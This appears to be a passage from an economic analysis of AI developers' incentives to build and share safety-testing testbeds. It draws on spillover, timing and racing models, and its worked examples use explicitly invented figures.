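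The spillover rate depends partly on the kind of work. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in a correction to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, note that generic research done before any product exists leaks more than specific, applied development. The rate is presumably near 1 for published code that any developer can run on its own models, since a rival saves about as much as the builder. It could be well below one-half for tests designed around one company's products and internal tools, even if the company publishes them. The last row of the table therefore seems the best guide to a general-purpose testbed that anyone can download. In that row, the leader spends about $1.6 million, compared with $8.2 million at the industry-profit level and $64 million at the efficient level. The direction of the gap is more believable than its size, because nobody has measured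 the costs or the spillover rate.

The economic model fits AI testing imperfectly because it treats testing as a cost per unit sold, while developers pay much of that cost once per AI model, however many customers it has. If a testbed reduced only these one-off costs, it would not change how much the rival sells, so the leader would lose no customers by sharing it. The leader would still ignore the rival's savings, so at any spillover rate above zero it would build less than the level that maximizes industry profit. The case for over-investment by that benchmark depends on cheaper testing leading to more sales, perhaps through more frequent releases.

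### What the leader loses by sharing

A developer can decide how much its testbed helps rivals, because it can choose not to publish. In the example, the leader earns $11.1 million with no testbed, $12.5 million if it builds one and the rival gets the full benefit, and $20 million if it keeps the testbed to itself. So a leader that has to share still builds something, but it would rather not share. The model doesn't explain why a developer would give a testbed away and get nothing back.

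*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) finds some of this reluctance in decisions about whether to release AI models openly. A model that beat the best existing open model by 10 more points on a 100-point benchmark was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released openly. Large technology companies were 20% more likely to release a model than other for-profit developers, other things being equal. Habibi argues that a company with many products of its own gains more when outsiders improve the model. This evidence applies only loosely to safety tests, because a developer doesn't normally sell them and so gives up less by publishing them than by publishing a model.

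Sharing looks better if both developers do it. Suppose both can build, and choose at the same time. If both keep their work secret, each builds 2.9 and earns $10.2 million. If both share everything, each builds only 1.4 but also benefits from the other's 1.4, so each gets the same total saving for a quarter of the cost and earns $16.3 million. Customers pay the same price in both cases.

But each developer would earn even more by using the other's testbed and hiding its own. If only one of them shares, it earns $4.1 million and the other earns $23 million. Secrecy is more profitable for each developer whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual sharing to mutual secrecy. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the developers would break a one-off promise to share. Rivals do sometimes share, however. Habibi cites ironmakers in Britain's Cleveland district in the 19th century, who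 freely exchanged improvements to their blast furnaces.

Sharing a testbed also doesn't ensure that developers build the right amount. At β = 1, the level that maximizes industry profit is 4.0 each, almost three times what the two developers would build independently. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin show that firms that set their research budgets jointly, but still compete for customers, spend more than independent firms when the spillover rate is above one-half, and less when it is below. Setting budgets jointly can therefore benefit customers too, though less than the efficient level would. For a testbed with little spillover, the same agreement would reduce investment and raise prices.

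### When the rival builds after the leader

In the next case, the leader builds first and the rival sees the result before building its own. *The Strategic Timing of R&D Agreements* (Marini, Petit and Sestini, 2011) collects the rankings for this case, drawing on work by Jin and colleagues. If the spillover rate is the same in both directions, the leader invests more than it would if both chose at the same time, unless the rate is exactly one-half, in which case the order makes no difference. The figures below apply the paper's formulas to the same invented numbers.

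| Spillover rate β | Each, if both choose at once | Leader | Follower | Each, at the industry-profit level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Below one-half, the leader builds more to discourage the follower from building. A larger testbed takes sales from the follower, and a developer with fewer sales gains less from reducing its cost per unit, so the follower builds less. Above one-half, the leader builds more to encourage the follower, because the leader benefits from what the follower adds. A larger testbed lowers the follower's costs and increases its sales, so the follower gains more from reducing its costs further and builds more.

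This encouragement is the opposite of the crowding out in Varian's model, because each further dollar of savings is as useful as the last and applies to more sales. For example, if two developers automate different stages of testing, each one's work can make the other's more worthwhile.

But going first raises the leader's investment only slightly, from 1.4 to 1.6 at β = 1, which is still far below 4.0. The leader's profit barely changes, while the follower's rises by $0.6 million. Jin and colleagues find more generally that sequential moves raise both firms' profits and social welfare when at least one firm's ratio of spillover to cross-slope is above one-half.

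When the spillover rate (β) is zero, total investment is 6.7, compared with 5.7 when both choose at once. In this example, 5.7 also happens to be the efficient total, given quantity competition, so a leader that tries to discourage its follower can push the total above the efficient level. The loss is about $0.35 million out of a total benefit of $57 million. The excess disappears once the spillover rate passes about 6%, so it is a problem for secret testbeds rather than shared ones.

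If the leader's testbed helps the follower but the follower's testbed harms the leader, the leader invests less than it would if both chose at once. With identical products, this happens when the spillover rate is above one-half from leader to follower and below one-half in the other direction. For example, if the leader publishes everything and its rival publishes nothing, the leader builds 0.7 when both choose at once but only 0.4 when it goes first, because building more would encourage the rival to invest more in work that the leader can't use. The rival builds more than 4 either way. *Leader, follower. Strategic investments with asymmetric spillovers* also finds that the follower can invest more than the leader when spillover from the leader is high enough.

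Marini and colleagues report a larger drop for the leader in this situation, but they compare the leader with investors who move at the same time and whose work spills over little to each other. With the numbers here, that comparison would be 0.4 against 2.9, and most of the difference would come from the higher spillover rather than the order of moves.

The generous developer may not want to go first. In the example with one-way sharing, it earns $4.7 million by going second and $4.2 million by going first. De Bondt and Henriques (1995), in *Strategic Investment with Asymmetric Spillovers*, find that if firms can choose their roles, the one that absorbs large spillovers leads, and differences in cost or research efficiency don't change this. Jin and colleagues find that when their model yields a single leader, that leader is the stronger firm. The two results agree if the developer with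 the best models also learns most from others, but a front-runner that publishes its tests may well learn least.

### Building to change what a rival does

These are cases of strategic investment, where a firm spends partly to influence a rival's later choices. *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984) sets out when this leads a firm to over-invest or under-invest, compared with what it would spend if it took the rival's behaviour as fixed. The direction depends on whether the investment makes the firm a tougher or softer competitor, and on whether the rival responds in kind or backs off (Nobel Prize background paper, 2018).

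*The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy* gives the nicknames for these strategies. A "top dog" invests heavily to look tough and make its rivals soft, like the leader with a secret testbed. A "fat cat" invests in being soft to make its rivals soft too, roughly like the leader when both developers share fully. A firm with a "lean and hungry look" holds back because investing would make it soft and its rivals tough, like the developer that publishes its tests while its rival keeps secrets.

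A leader can also build a larger testbed to keep a rival out of the market. Suppose only the leader can build a testbed, nothing leaks, and the rival must spend $3 million to enter. If the leader builds a testbed of size 4.0, the rival enters because it can earn $4 million before that cost. If the leader builds 4.8, the rival can't cover its entry cost and stays out, and the leader earns nearly $32 million instead of $20 million. A leader facing no threat of entry would build only 3.3, so anything above that is strategic over-investment. This strategy depends on keeping the testbed private, because a larger testbed makes entry more attractive once the spillover rate exceeds one-half. A developer that gives away a general-purpose testbed is therefore probably not using it to keep rivals out in this way.

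The predictions also depend on whether firms compete on price or quantity. In Fudenberg and Tirole's entry example, as retold in the Nobel Prize paper, firms compete on price. An incumbent with lower costs will charge less, and its rival will then cut its own price, so an incumbent that expects to share the market under-invests to avoid a price war. AI developers order computing capacity long in advance, which resembles quantity competition, but they can change their prices quickly. The prediction that a leader will over-invest in a secret testbed is therefore fragile. The prediction that it will under-invest in a fully shared testbed seems more robust, because the leader ignores its rival's savings and its customers' gains under both kinds of competition.

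In other models, over-investment relative to the efficient benchmark can be much worse. The Nobel Prize paper gives an example from Tirole's 1988 textbook, in which two firms compete on price and can each pay to adopt a technology that lowers their production costs. The price of adopting it falls over time, but one firm adopts early to get ahead of the other, and the cost uses up all the profit it will ever make from the technology. Customers still pay the old price, so society gains nothing. But these firms are racing for an advantage over each other, which a testbed that is free to everyone doesn't provide.

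### When a rival's accident hurts the leader

The model includes only the money that a testbed saves. It leaves out an important safety reason for sharing, since an accident at one developer can hurt the others. If a rival's AI system caused serious damage, governments might restrict all similar systems, and customers might trust none of them. The leader would therefore gain from better testing at its rival, even if that rival took some of its sales.

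In the example where only the leader builds, full sharing costs it $7.5 million in profit. If an accident at the rival would cost the leader $500 million, sharing pays once it lowers the chance of that accident by more than 1.5 percentage points. The $500 million is invented, but an industry-wide halt could easily cost a large developer more. Avoiding such a loss is probably the strongest selfish reason to share tests for catastrophic abilities. It applies much less to tests for ordinary product faults, where a rival's failure may send customers to the leader.

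But sharing a testbed doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. The rival might not use it, or might treat a pass as permission to release something it would otherwise have held back. Cheaper testing also increases the rival's sales. In the example, the rival sells 2 million units if the leader keeps its testbed secret and 3.75 million if the leader shares it. If the risk of an accident grows in proportion to sales, better testing has to cut the risk per unit by nearly half to keep the rival's total risk the same.

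Fear of accidents also leads the leader to build more, but still less than the level that maximizes the two developers' combined profit. Suppose each dollar the rival saves per unit also reduces the leader's expected loss from accidents by $1 million. At β = 1, the leader's choice then rises from 1.25 to 1.8, while the level that maximizes combined profit rises from 2.9 to 3.5. The leader now counts its own losses from the rival's accidents, but it still ignores what the rival saves. If accidents also hurt the public, the efficient level is higher still.

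### When tests teach rivals to build stronger models

Sharing a safety tool can also help a rival make its models more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues acknowledged. A set of hacking tasks with automatic scoring can show whether a model is dangerous, but a developer could also train a model on them to make it better at hacking. Even if nobody trains on a test, a rival can use it to see which abilities its models lack and whether its latest changes helped.

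A rival that is behind may learn more from such a test than the leader, which already knows how to build the ability. In the model, this corresponds to a spillover rate above 1. If the rival gains one and a half times as much as the leader, the amount the leader chooses to build falls to about 0.6. If the rival gains twice as much, the leader's saving wins it no extra sales, so it builds nothing. As the rival's gain increases, the industry-profit level rises because the two developers together gain more from the testbed.

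Faster progress at the rival may harm society, though, particularly if the ability is dangerous. In that case, the leader's reluctance to share protects the public as well as its own sales, and a small shared testbed is not necessarily too small. As a compromise, the leader could publish the general code for running and scoring tests but show the most revealing scenarios only to trusted evaluators. The rival would still save on testing but learn less about how to build the dangerous ability.

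## Build now or wait: timing when access is free

A developer that builds a testbed of the right size but years too late has still invested too little. In Varian's model, the leader built at once if the losses from delay were large enough. If either developer can build, building gets cheaper every year, and whoever doesn't build can use the result for free, each would rather the other did it. The testbed may therefore arrive late.

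### This year or next year

Suppose a testbed costs $10 million to build this year and $8 million next year. Having it a year earlier is worth $3 million to each of two developers, A and B. If A knows it will otherwise have to build the testbed next year, it should build now, because it pays $2 million more but gains $3 million.

But suppose there is an even chance that B will build next year. Waiting then costs A $4 million on average, while building now costs it $7 million, net of the $3 million gain. So A waits, and so does B if it reasons the same way. Together they lose $4 million, because testing a year earlier would have been worth $6 million to the pair and cost only $2 million extra. A would wait even if the chance that B will build were only 13%.

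| Situation (all figures in $ million) | Cost to A of building now, less its gain | Expected cost to A of waiting | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A will certainly have to build next year | 7 | 8 | build |
| Even chance that B builds next year | 7 | 4 | wait |
| Even chance, and earlier testing is worth 7 to A | 3 | 4 | build |
| Even chance, and the user pays the builder 4 | 3 | 4 | build |
| A will certainly have to build, but for only 5 next year | 7 | 5 | wait |

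In the last row, the two developers together would still gain $1 million if A built now. If next year's cost were only $3 million, waiting would be better for the pair as well, so a delay is not always under-investment.

### How the access price sets the date

Vareda and Hoernig (2007), in *The race for telecoms infrastructure investment with bypass*, study two telecoms companies that can each build a new network at any date they choose. The cost of building falls over time, and whichever company builds first must let the other use its network at a regulated price.

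Let a be what a year's use is worth to the leader (here, the developer that builds first), b what it is worth to the rival, and s what it is worth to customers. The rival pays the leader P a year for access. Delaying construction by a year saves the interest on the cost plus that year's fall in the cost. This saving shrinks as the technology gets cheaper, and the right time to build is when it no longer exceeds the yearly gain from having the testbed. The three dates differ in whose gain counts:

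- the leader's own preferred date: saving = a + P
- the industry-profit date: saving = a + b
- the efficient date: saving = a + b + s

The access price appears only in the leader's rule, because it is a transfer that cancels out when everyone's gains and losses are added together. When access is free, the leader counts only a, so it builds later than the efficient date if b + s is positive.

A developer may build before its preferred date to stop its rival from becoming the builder. The builder earns a + P per year and the rival earns b − P, so the builder's advantage is a − b + 2P per year. At an interest rate r, this is worth (a − b + 2P)/r over all future years. Once the cost of building falls below that amount, a developer does better by building than by using what its rival builds. If this happens before the builder's preferred date, each developer tries to build just before the other,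 and one of them builds as soon as the two roles are equally profitable. Otherwise neither wants to go first, and whichever eventually builds does so at its preferred date.

Suppose a testbed costs $20 million today, the cost falls at a rate of 30% a year, and interest is 10%, so delay saves 40% of the current cost per year. The testbed is worth $3 million a year to each developer and $1 million a year to customers. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that nobody builds a second testbed, although Vareda and Hoernig allow for one.

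| Access price ($ million a year) | What the developers do | Years until someone builds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | wait | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | wait | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | race | 2.3 |
| 0.75 | race | 1.0 (the industry-profit date) |
| 0.875 | race | 0.4 (the efficient date) |
| 1 | race | 0 |

When access is free, the testbed arrives 2.3 years after the industry-profit date and 2.8 years after the efficient date. Developers switch from waiting to racing when the access price reaches about $430,000 a year. At a price of $1 million, someone builds immediately, which is too early by both benchmarks.

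Vareda and Hoernig prove that when two equal firms wait for each other, the leader always builds later than the efficient date. The firms wait only if the user's benefit, b, is greater than the access price, P. This makes a + P less than a + b, so the leader is late by the industry-profit benchmark. As long as customers don't lose from the investment, a + P is also less than a + b + s, so the leader is late by the efficiency benchmark too.

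### When developers race despite free access

In the journal version, *Racing for Investment under Mandatory Access*, Vareda and Hoernig (2010) write that firms wait when the access price is low and race when it is high. The 2007 proofs show only that firms always race if the price equals the user's whole gain, and may either wait or race at lower prices.

Suppose the tests in the example suit the builder's models better, so that the rival gains only $2 million a year. The builder's advantage of $1 million a year is worth $10 million over time, so the developers race even though access is free. One of them builds after 2.3 years, still later than the efficient date of about one year. But if the rival gains less than $1.6 million a year, the winner of the race builds before the efficient date. Developers can therefore over-invest by building a free testbed too early, provided that building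 it brings a large advantage that users don't get. For general-purpose code, where the spillover rate is probably near 1, developers seem more likely to wait.

Real developers are rarely equal. Vareda and Hoernig find that when one firm can build more cheaply than its rival, it builds first. If its cost advantage is large, it has no reason to fear a race and builds on the date it prefers. With free access, that date is still later than the efficient one unless the rival loses at least as much from the testbed as customers gain.

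The builder could also keep the testbed to itself for a while before sharing it. Vareda and Hoernig call this an access holiday, and suggest it as a way to reward the first investor before a low access price applies. If a year of exclusive use were worth $5 million to the builder instead of $3 million, it would build about two and a half months sooner. But the rival would get access more than nine months later than without the holiday, so a holiday is a poor way to speed up testing across the industry.

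### Who builds when nobody wants to go first

In game theory, a war of attrition is a contest in which each player wants the other to move first. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) describes the opposite, preemption, in which players race to move first. In Vareda and Hoernig's solution, one firm builds at its preferred date, but the solution doesn't determine which firm. If the developers can't settle who builds, the delay may last longer than 3.3 years. By then the testbed costs $7.5 million. The builder would lose almost nothing by waiting another month, and would save the full amount if a rival decided to build. If each developer decides at random when to build, with odds that leave the other indifferent between building and waiting, the median further delay is about two years.

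Maeda is more optimistic in *Optimal Stopping Game with Investment Spillover Effect for Energy Infrastructure*. In this model, once someone invests, everyone can use the investment for free from the next period. If the cost meets a certain condition, one firm builds at the date it would have chosen alone and the other never has to build. Maeda concludes that competition leads to an efficient outcome because nobody pays for the same thing twice. But the single investment can still come too late to be efficient, because a firm choosing its date alone ignores what the other firm would gain from an earlier start.

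### When each developer gains from the others' use

A rival's use of the testbed sometimes benefits the builder beyond the access price, which the analysis so far has left out. If several developers run the same tests, each can compare its results with the others', and a regulator can learn to read one kind of report. *Optimal Investment in Network Infrastructures* (Bianchi and Yamashita, 2024) studies this situation, using digital payment systems as its main example.

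In their model, a firm gains from the common system only if the other firm uses it too and demand is high. Neither firm knows the level of demand until one has run the system for a year. The first firm pays for that year with no return, and its rival learns the result for free. The first firm has a reason to welcome users, but it risks building a system that nobody joins.

The incentive to go first then depends on who sets the payments. Suppose each developer has a 60% chance of gaining $10 million from joint use and otherwise gains nothing, and only that developer knows which. There is an 80% chance that demand is high, and using the system costs each developer $1 million a year. The table applies Bianchi and Yamashita's solutions to these invented numbers. The last row assumes no payments, a case they don't study.

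| Who sets the payments | How often the leader builds | How often both end up using it | Average combined gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient outcome | 100% | 67% | 7.3 |
| The leader | 100% | 48% | 5.7 |
| The follower | 60% | 48% | 6.1 |
| Nobody (free access) | 60% | 29% | 4.6 |

A leader that sets the fees always builds, but it shuts out a follower with nothing to gain, even when the leader itself would gain $10 million from joint use. Shutting that follower out lets the leader charge a high-value follower more, because the high-value follower can no longer get better terms by pretending to have little to gain. If the follower sets the terms, a leader with little to gain doesn't build because it expects too small a reward, which economists call a hold-up problem.

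Free access does worst here because some users need a subsidy to adopt. A follower with nothing to gain won't spend $1 million on adopting the system, even though the leader would be willing to pay the follower to join. Bianchi and Yamashita's best scheme subsidizes such a follower. For AI testing, this suggests giving engineering help to developers that adopt a common test. The model leaves out customers, so the efficient row counts only the two developers' gains.

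Bianchi and Yamashita also compare building early, when one firm is in the market, with building later, when both are. A regulator that can require both firms to use the same system does better by waiting, because it can then ask both what they would gain and avoid building something neither wants. Without that power, building early can be better, because once both firms are in the market, each can build its own system. They contrast Brazil, where the central bank made the largest institutions join the payment platform PIX from its launch, with Bangladesh, where a public scheme started without all the major providers and had little success.

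They don't model a firm that delays building to learn from a rival. In their setup, if nobody builds in the first period, it is too late to build.

### Waiting for a rival's results in the North Sea

Oil exploration offers evidence of how much such waiting can cost. An exploration well shows whether there is oil nearby, so a company can save money by letting its neighbours drill first. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) uses records of British offshore wells from 1964 to 1990 to estimate a model of when companies drill. The estimates imply that a company had a 64% chance of seeing a rival's result, although the data stayed confidential for about five years.

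In Hodgson's simulations, removing the incentive to free-ride brought exploration forward by about a year and a half and raised the industry's surplus by 52%. Perfect sharing of results, with the incentive to wait held at its original level, raised the surplus by 24%, because companies drilled fewer wells in places that others knew to be poor. With both effects operating, publishing results immediately was the best policy tried and raised the surplus by 28%. A confidentiality period of seven and a half years also did better than the actual five.

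These are simulated gains to the industry, and the percentages don't carry over to AI. But the finding that the benefits of immediate publication can outweigh the harm from free-riding is relevant to developers that publish test results. The temptation to wait may be stronger for a shared testbed, because a developer that waits can get the whole tool, while an oil company that waits for its neighbours' results still has to drill its own wells.

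Companies can also drill too much. Hendricks and Kovenock (1989), in *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency*, find that this tends to happen when companies believe an area holds a lot of oil, and that they tend to drill too little when they believe it holds little. If rights to the information are clear, bargaining over them can correct too little drilling but not too much, because companies have a reason to hide what they know. By analogy, developers might all build tests for a danger that everyone considers likely and neglect one that most consider remote.

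### What makes AI testing urgent, and what rewards patience

A developer has more reason to build early if it needs to test a new model before release. Bengio and colleagues note that postponing the release risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. In the first example, the need to test before release raises the value of earlier testing from $3 million to $7 million, so A builds.

Early tests also shape later ones, because their builders learn which scenarios are informative and which ones models can game. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes a similar point about safety research in general. In Gan's model of a single laboratory, safety knowledge gained now lowers the danger of every later AI model. However, later research may be more productive, and its results have less time to go out of date before the strongest AI models arrive. Gan notes that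 nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides, so we can't tell from the model which effect is larger.

Developers have a reason to wait if the same work will take fewer resources later. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory's computing power quadruples in a year, so work that would take half of it today would take an eighth a year later. Better models can presumably also write much of the testing code that engineers write now. Test scenarios also become outdated quickly, so a set built a year early may be of little use when the model it was meant to test is ready.

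The parts of a testbed are therefore best built at different times. Sealed-off environments and the code that runs tests stay useful across several generations of models, which favours building them early. Scenarios are better written shortly before they are needed for a particular model. By then a developer has its own urgent reason to pay for them, so long delays are more likely for the shared environments and code.

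## Recent models of AI developers' spending on safety

Most of the models so far are about other goods and industries, but four papers from 2025 and 2026 deal with AI developers directly. None of them models a free testbed that rivals use. In two of them the users pay the developer, and in the other two nobody chooses how much to spend on safety. The papers still show what a leader does when the law makes others finish its safety work, and how much of the benefit of better safety work remains when it leads developers to race faster.

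### When the law makes someone else finish the job

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes two companies, a generalist that develops a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator announces the minimum safety level that each must reach, and the companies agree how to split the revenue, which depends only on the final product. The generalist then brings the model to some level of safety. The specialist sees that level and either raises it or walks away, in which case neither company earns anything.

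As an invented example, suppose each point of safety brings in $20 million, which the specialist and the generalist split equally, and adding x points costs the company that does it x² million dollars. The specialist receives $10 million for each point it adds, and after x points the next one costs it about $2x million, so it adds 5 points regardless of what the generalist has done. The generalist has the same revenue and costs per point, so it also adds 5. The product ends up with 10 points of safety, and each company makes a profit of $75 million.

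Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product, which already has 10 points of safety, to have at least 8, and requires nothing of the generalist. If the generalist builds nothing, the specialist has to add all 8 points itself, and it will, because it still makes $16 million. The generalist then gets half the revenue from 8 points, or $80 million, at no cost. That is more than the $75 million it makes without the rule, so it builds nothing and safety falls from 10 to 8.

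| Minimum set by law | Generalist builds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit ($ million) | Specialist's profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| 8 for the specialist | 0 | 8 | 8 | 80 | 16 |
| 12 for the specialist | 1.0 | 11.0 | 12 | 119 | 0 |
| 20 for the specialist | 5.9 | 14.1 | 20 | 166 | 0 |
| 10 for the generalist, 20 for the specialist | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

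In this example, any minimum between 7.5 and 10 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety, by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this shape, some weak minimum always lowers safety as long as both companies get a share of the revenue. The drop can be small, and is only 2% in their own worked example, where the two companies choose a new revenue split under the rule. The range of harmful minimums also shrinks when the generalist's share is low. At a 20% share, it runs only from 9 to 10.

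Without the rule, the specialist adds 5 points whatever the generalist does, so the generalist can't shift work onto it. With the rule, the specialist fills whatever gap the generalist leaves, like the follower in Varian's model. A minimum above 10 can't lower safety, but the generalist still does only enough to keep the specialist from dropping out.

A rule that binds both companies works better. In the last row of the table, safety doubles, reaching the industry-profit level, and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. They can't reach this level through a promise alone, because each pays for all of its own work but gets only half of the revenue from it, so each would cut back when its turn came. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask to be regulated.

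The generalist and the specialist are business partners, so the result applies only partly to rivals. The generalist takes half the revenue, so it gains from every point the specialist adds. A developer gets no revenue from its rival's tests, so it would rely on a regulated rival only if it benefited from the rival's testing in some other way, for example because an accident at the rival would hurt the whole industry. A leader that shares its tests to prevent such accidents might stop if the law made rivals test for themselves, even if the legal minimum were lower than what the shared testbed achieved. The last part of the mechanism doesn't apply to rivals, because the generalist invests under a strict rule to keep its partner in business, and a leader might be glad to see a rival leave the market.

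### A provider whose customers compete

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) also models an upstream developer that invests first, but this developer has several customers that compete with each other. In one of the paper's examples, travel agencies use the same AI model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the model's provider is not directly harmed.

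The provider first decides how much safety data to collect for training its model, then bargains with each customer over a fee. Next, the customers decide how much safety data of their own to add, and finally how much of their product to sell. More safety data reduces accidents, which lowers the cost per sale, though each addition helps less. The provider's data helps every customer, but it suits their tasks less well than data they collect themselves.

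Each customer has a target for the total safety data behind its product and collects whatever part of that total the provider has not supplied. The target is usually above the industry-profit level because a customer with fewer accidents takes sales from the others, as the leader with a secret testbed did.

The table applies Tsoy's formulas to customers whose products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), assuming that doubling the data halves the avoidable accident costs. Market welfare here means the companies' profits plus what buyers gain from the product. It leaves out the harm accidents do to people, which the efficient level takes into account.

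| Number of competing customers | Their target, compared with the industry-profit level | Their target, compared with the level that maximizes market welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% higher | 6% lower |
| 5 | 91% higher | 9% higher |

The provider, by contrast, tends to collect too little safety data, because bargaining gives it only part of the money its data saves each customer. Suppose five customers each want 40 units of safety data, and collecting a unit costs a customer $10,000. The provider can collect a unit for $1,000, but its data is less relevant, so n units from the provider replace only √n units of a customer's own. If the provider captures half of each customer's saving through a flat subscription, it collects about 156 units. These replace 12.5 units for each customer, who then collects the other 27.5. The industry would reach the same target at the lowest total cost if the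 provider collected 625 units and each customer collected 15.

Final safety is the same either way, because the customers make up the difference. The industry loses about $160,000 because five companies separately collect expensive data that the provider could have supplied to all of them. So when several companies build similar safety tools, the cause may be too little spending on a shared one, even though from outside this would look just like over-investment.

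Customers don't always make up for a shortfall in the provider's investment. The provider charges each customer a fee, so it invests more when it has more customers. With enough customers, it supplies so much that they collect nothing themselves, and any shortfall then lowers final safety.

In the example with five customers, the provider would collect only about 79 units if it charged per token (the small piece of text in which AI companies measure use) instead of a flat subscription. A charge per token raises a customer's cost per sale, which makes the customer less competitive and therefore willing to pay less in total.

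In Tsoy's model, a free testbed corresponds to a provider that captures none of the saving. Such a provider collects no extra safety data, and the five customers spend about $2 million on their own. Developers do build free testbeds, presumably because they use them on their own models and may themselves suffer from accidents. Tsoy's model leaves out both reasons, as well as any competition between the provider and its users. An extension in which customers can switch to an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, comes closest to including a free shared good. If customers do switch, total safety investment is generally lower, because no provider is adding data for all of them. But the extension takes the open-weight model as given, so it doesn't explain who would pay for improvements.

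Tsoy analyzes only everyday failures such as toxic language and bad advice, so the finding that competition pushes customers to invest heavily applies to faults that buyers or regulators punish. It gives little reason to expect the same for tests of catastrophic abilities.

### Why regulation doesn't backfire in the second model

In Tsoy's model, a minimum imposed only on the customers never lowers safety. If the minimum is below their target, it changes nothing, because they would have reached the target whatever the provider did. If it is above the target, the customers must collect more data, and the provider collects at least as much as before. The provider still gains from saving its customers money, because it bargains over the fee after it has invested. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the two companies fix their revenue shares beforehand and the specialist pays its own costs,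 so the generalist gains nothing by reducing them. Whether such a minimum can backfire therefore seems to depend on whether the leader is paid for making its followers' safety work cheaper. A developer that gives its testbed away isn't paid for this, so it is closer to the generalist.

A regulator could instead require the provider to meet a minimum. The customers would then collect less themselves, but total safety wouldn't fall unless the rule was so strict that the provider left the market. A subsidy to the provider could correct its under-investment more directly, and the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

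If a court moves part of the customers' existing liability for accidents to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and nobody's safety investment or profit changes. Adding new liability gives everyone more reason to prevent accidents but also makes the business less profitable, which reduces investment. The first effect is stronger when safety work can prevent most of the accidents.

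Liability would affect a free testbed differently. A developer that charges nothing couldn't raise its fee to cover liability for accidents at companies that relied on its tests, so it would have to bear the cost itself or stop sharing. Lawmakers who want developers to share tests should probably be careful about making them liable for how others use those tests.

### Why racing developers speed up when safety work improves

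Developers that compete for the lead may respond to better safety work by taking more risk elsewhere. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three developers improving their AI systems from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The developers simultaneously choose what fixed share of their own computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Each developer uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

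A developer that finishes earlier gets its reward sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize. A developer a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. But a catastrophe caused by any one of them destroys all three businesses. Delay can reduce this risk because safety knowledge accumulates in the meantime.

A developer deciding whether to slow down by a month compares the danger the month removes with what it would lose by arriving later. It bears that whole loss but counts only a third of the reduction in danger, because its own business is only a third of what is at stake. The delay is worthwhile to it only if each month lowers cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger over the period, by at least 0.083. (A cumulative hazard of 0.083 on its own means about an 8% chance of catastrophe.) If a common rule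 slowed all three developers together, none would lose ground to a rival and the industry would count the whole reduction, so a reduction of 0.0025 per month would be enough.

In Gan's main scenario, the racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the common rule that maximizes their combined payoff, they would finish in 69 months and face a 6% chance. These figures are not forecasts, since the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the developers spend 50%.

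In this scenario, more productive safety research makes each month of delay less valuable because it leaves less danger for the delay to remove. The developers therefore speed up until a month of delay is again worth 0.083 to them. The table shows the effect when all three developers get the same improvement. Gan reports the research shares, the 63% and the final risk of 54% (53.6% before rounding). The 46%, the 66% and the months in the last two rows come from running the paper's equations with those shares.

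| Safety work at all three developers | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Risk if they kept their old research share | Risk after they speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 50% | 18.0 | 75% | 75% |
| Safety research 25% more productive | 61% | 16.9 | 63% | 66% |
| Safety research gets 25% of computing power instead of 5% | 75% | 15.8 | 46% | 54% |

In both cases, faster racing cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk. The improvements are still worth having, but estimates of their value that assume developers won't change their behavior would be about a third too high.

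Better tools could lead developers to slow down rather than speed up if safety research is much less productive than the scenario assumes. If developers learned nothing about safety, delay would only prolong the danger. As safety research becomes more productive, the value of a month's delay first rises and then falls. Gan's racing developers are close to the peak, where a 10% improvement reduces the value of delay by only 2%.

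### What the scenario implies for a shared testbed

A good testbed would presumably make safety research more productive, as in the second row of the table, where the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25% to 34%. If each developer stands to have a business worth $100 billion once the danger is past, that improvement is worth about $9 billion to each, ignoring the value of finishing slightly earlier. If the benefit scales in proportion, a testbed that raised productivity by only 1% would be worth about $360 million to each. The $100 billion is invented, and the result depends heavily on the 75% risk of catastrophe, but it suggests that a developer that believed in such a scenario would have a strong selfish reason to build a testbed.

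The builder would also have a strong reason to share the testbed. If it kept the testbed to itself, only its own models would become safer, and they account for a third of the danger. But the builder would still spend less than the amount that maximizes the industry's total profit, because the last dollar it spent would be worth about three dollars to the three developers combined. Faster racing makes the testbed less valuable to everyone but doesn't remove this gap.

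Gan doesn't draw these conclusions. The model fixes each developer's safety effort, so it can't show whether anyone would build the testbed. Safety effort has to be fixed because the model leaves out revenue from customers during the race. A developer free to choose would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety research, since in the model it loses nothing by neglecting them.

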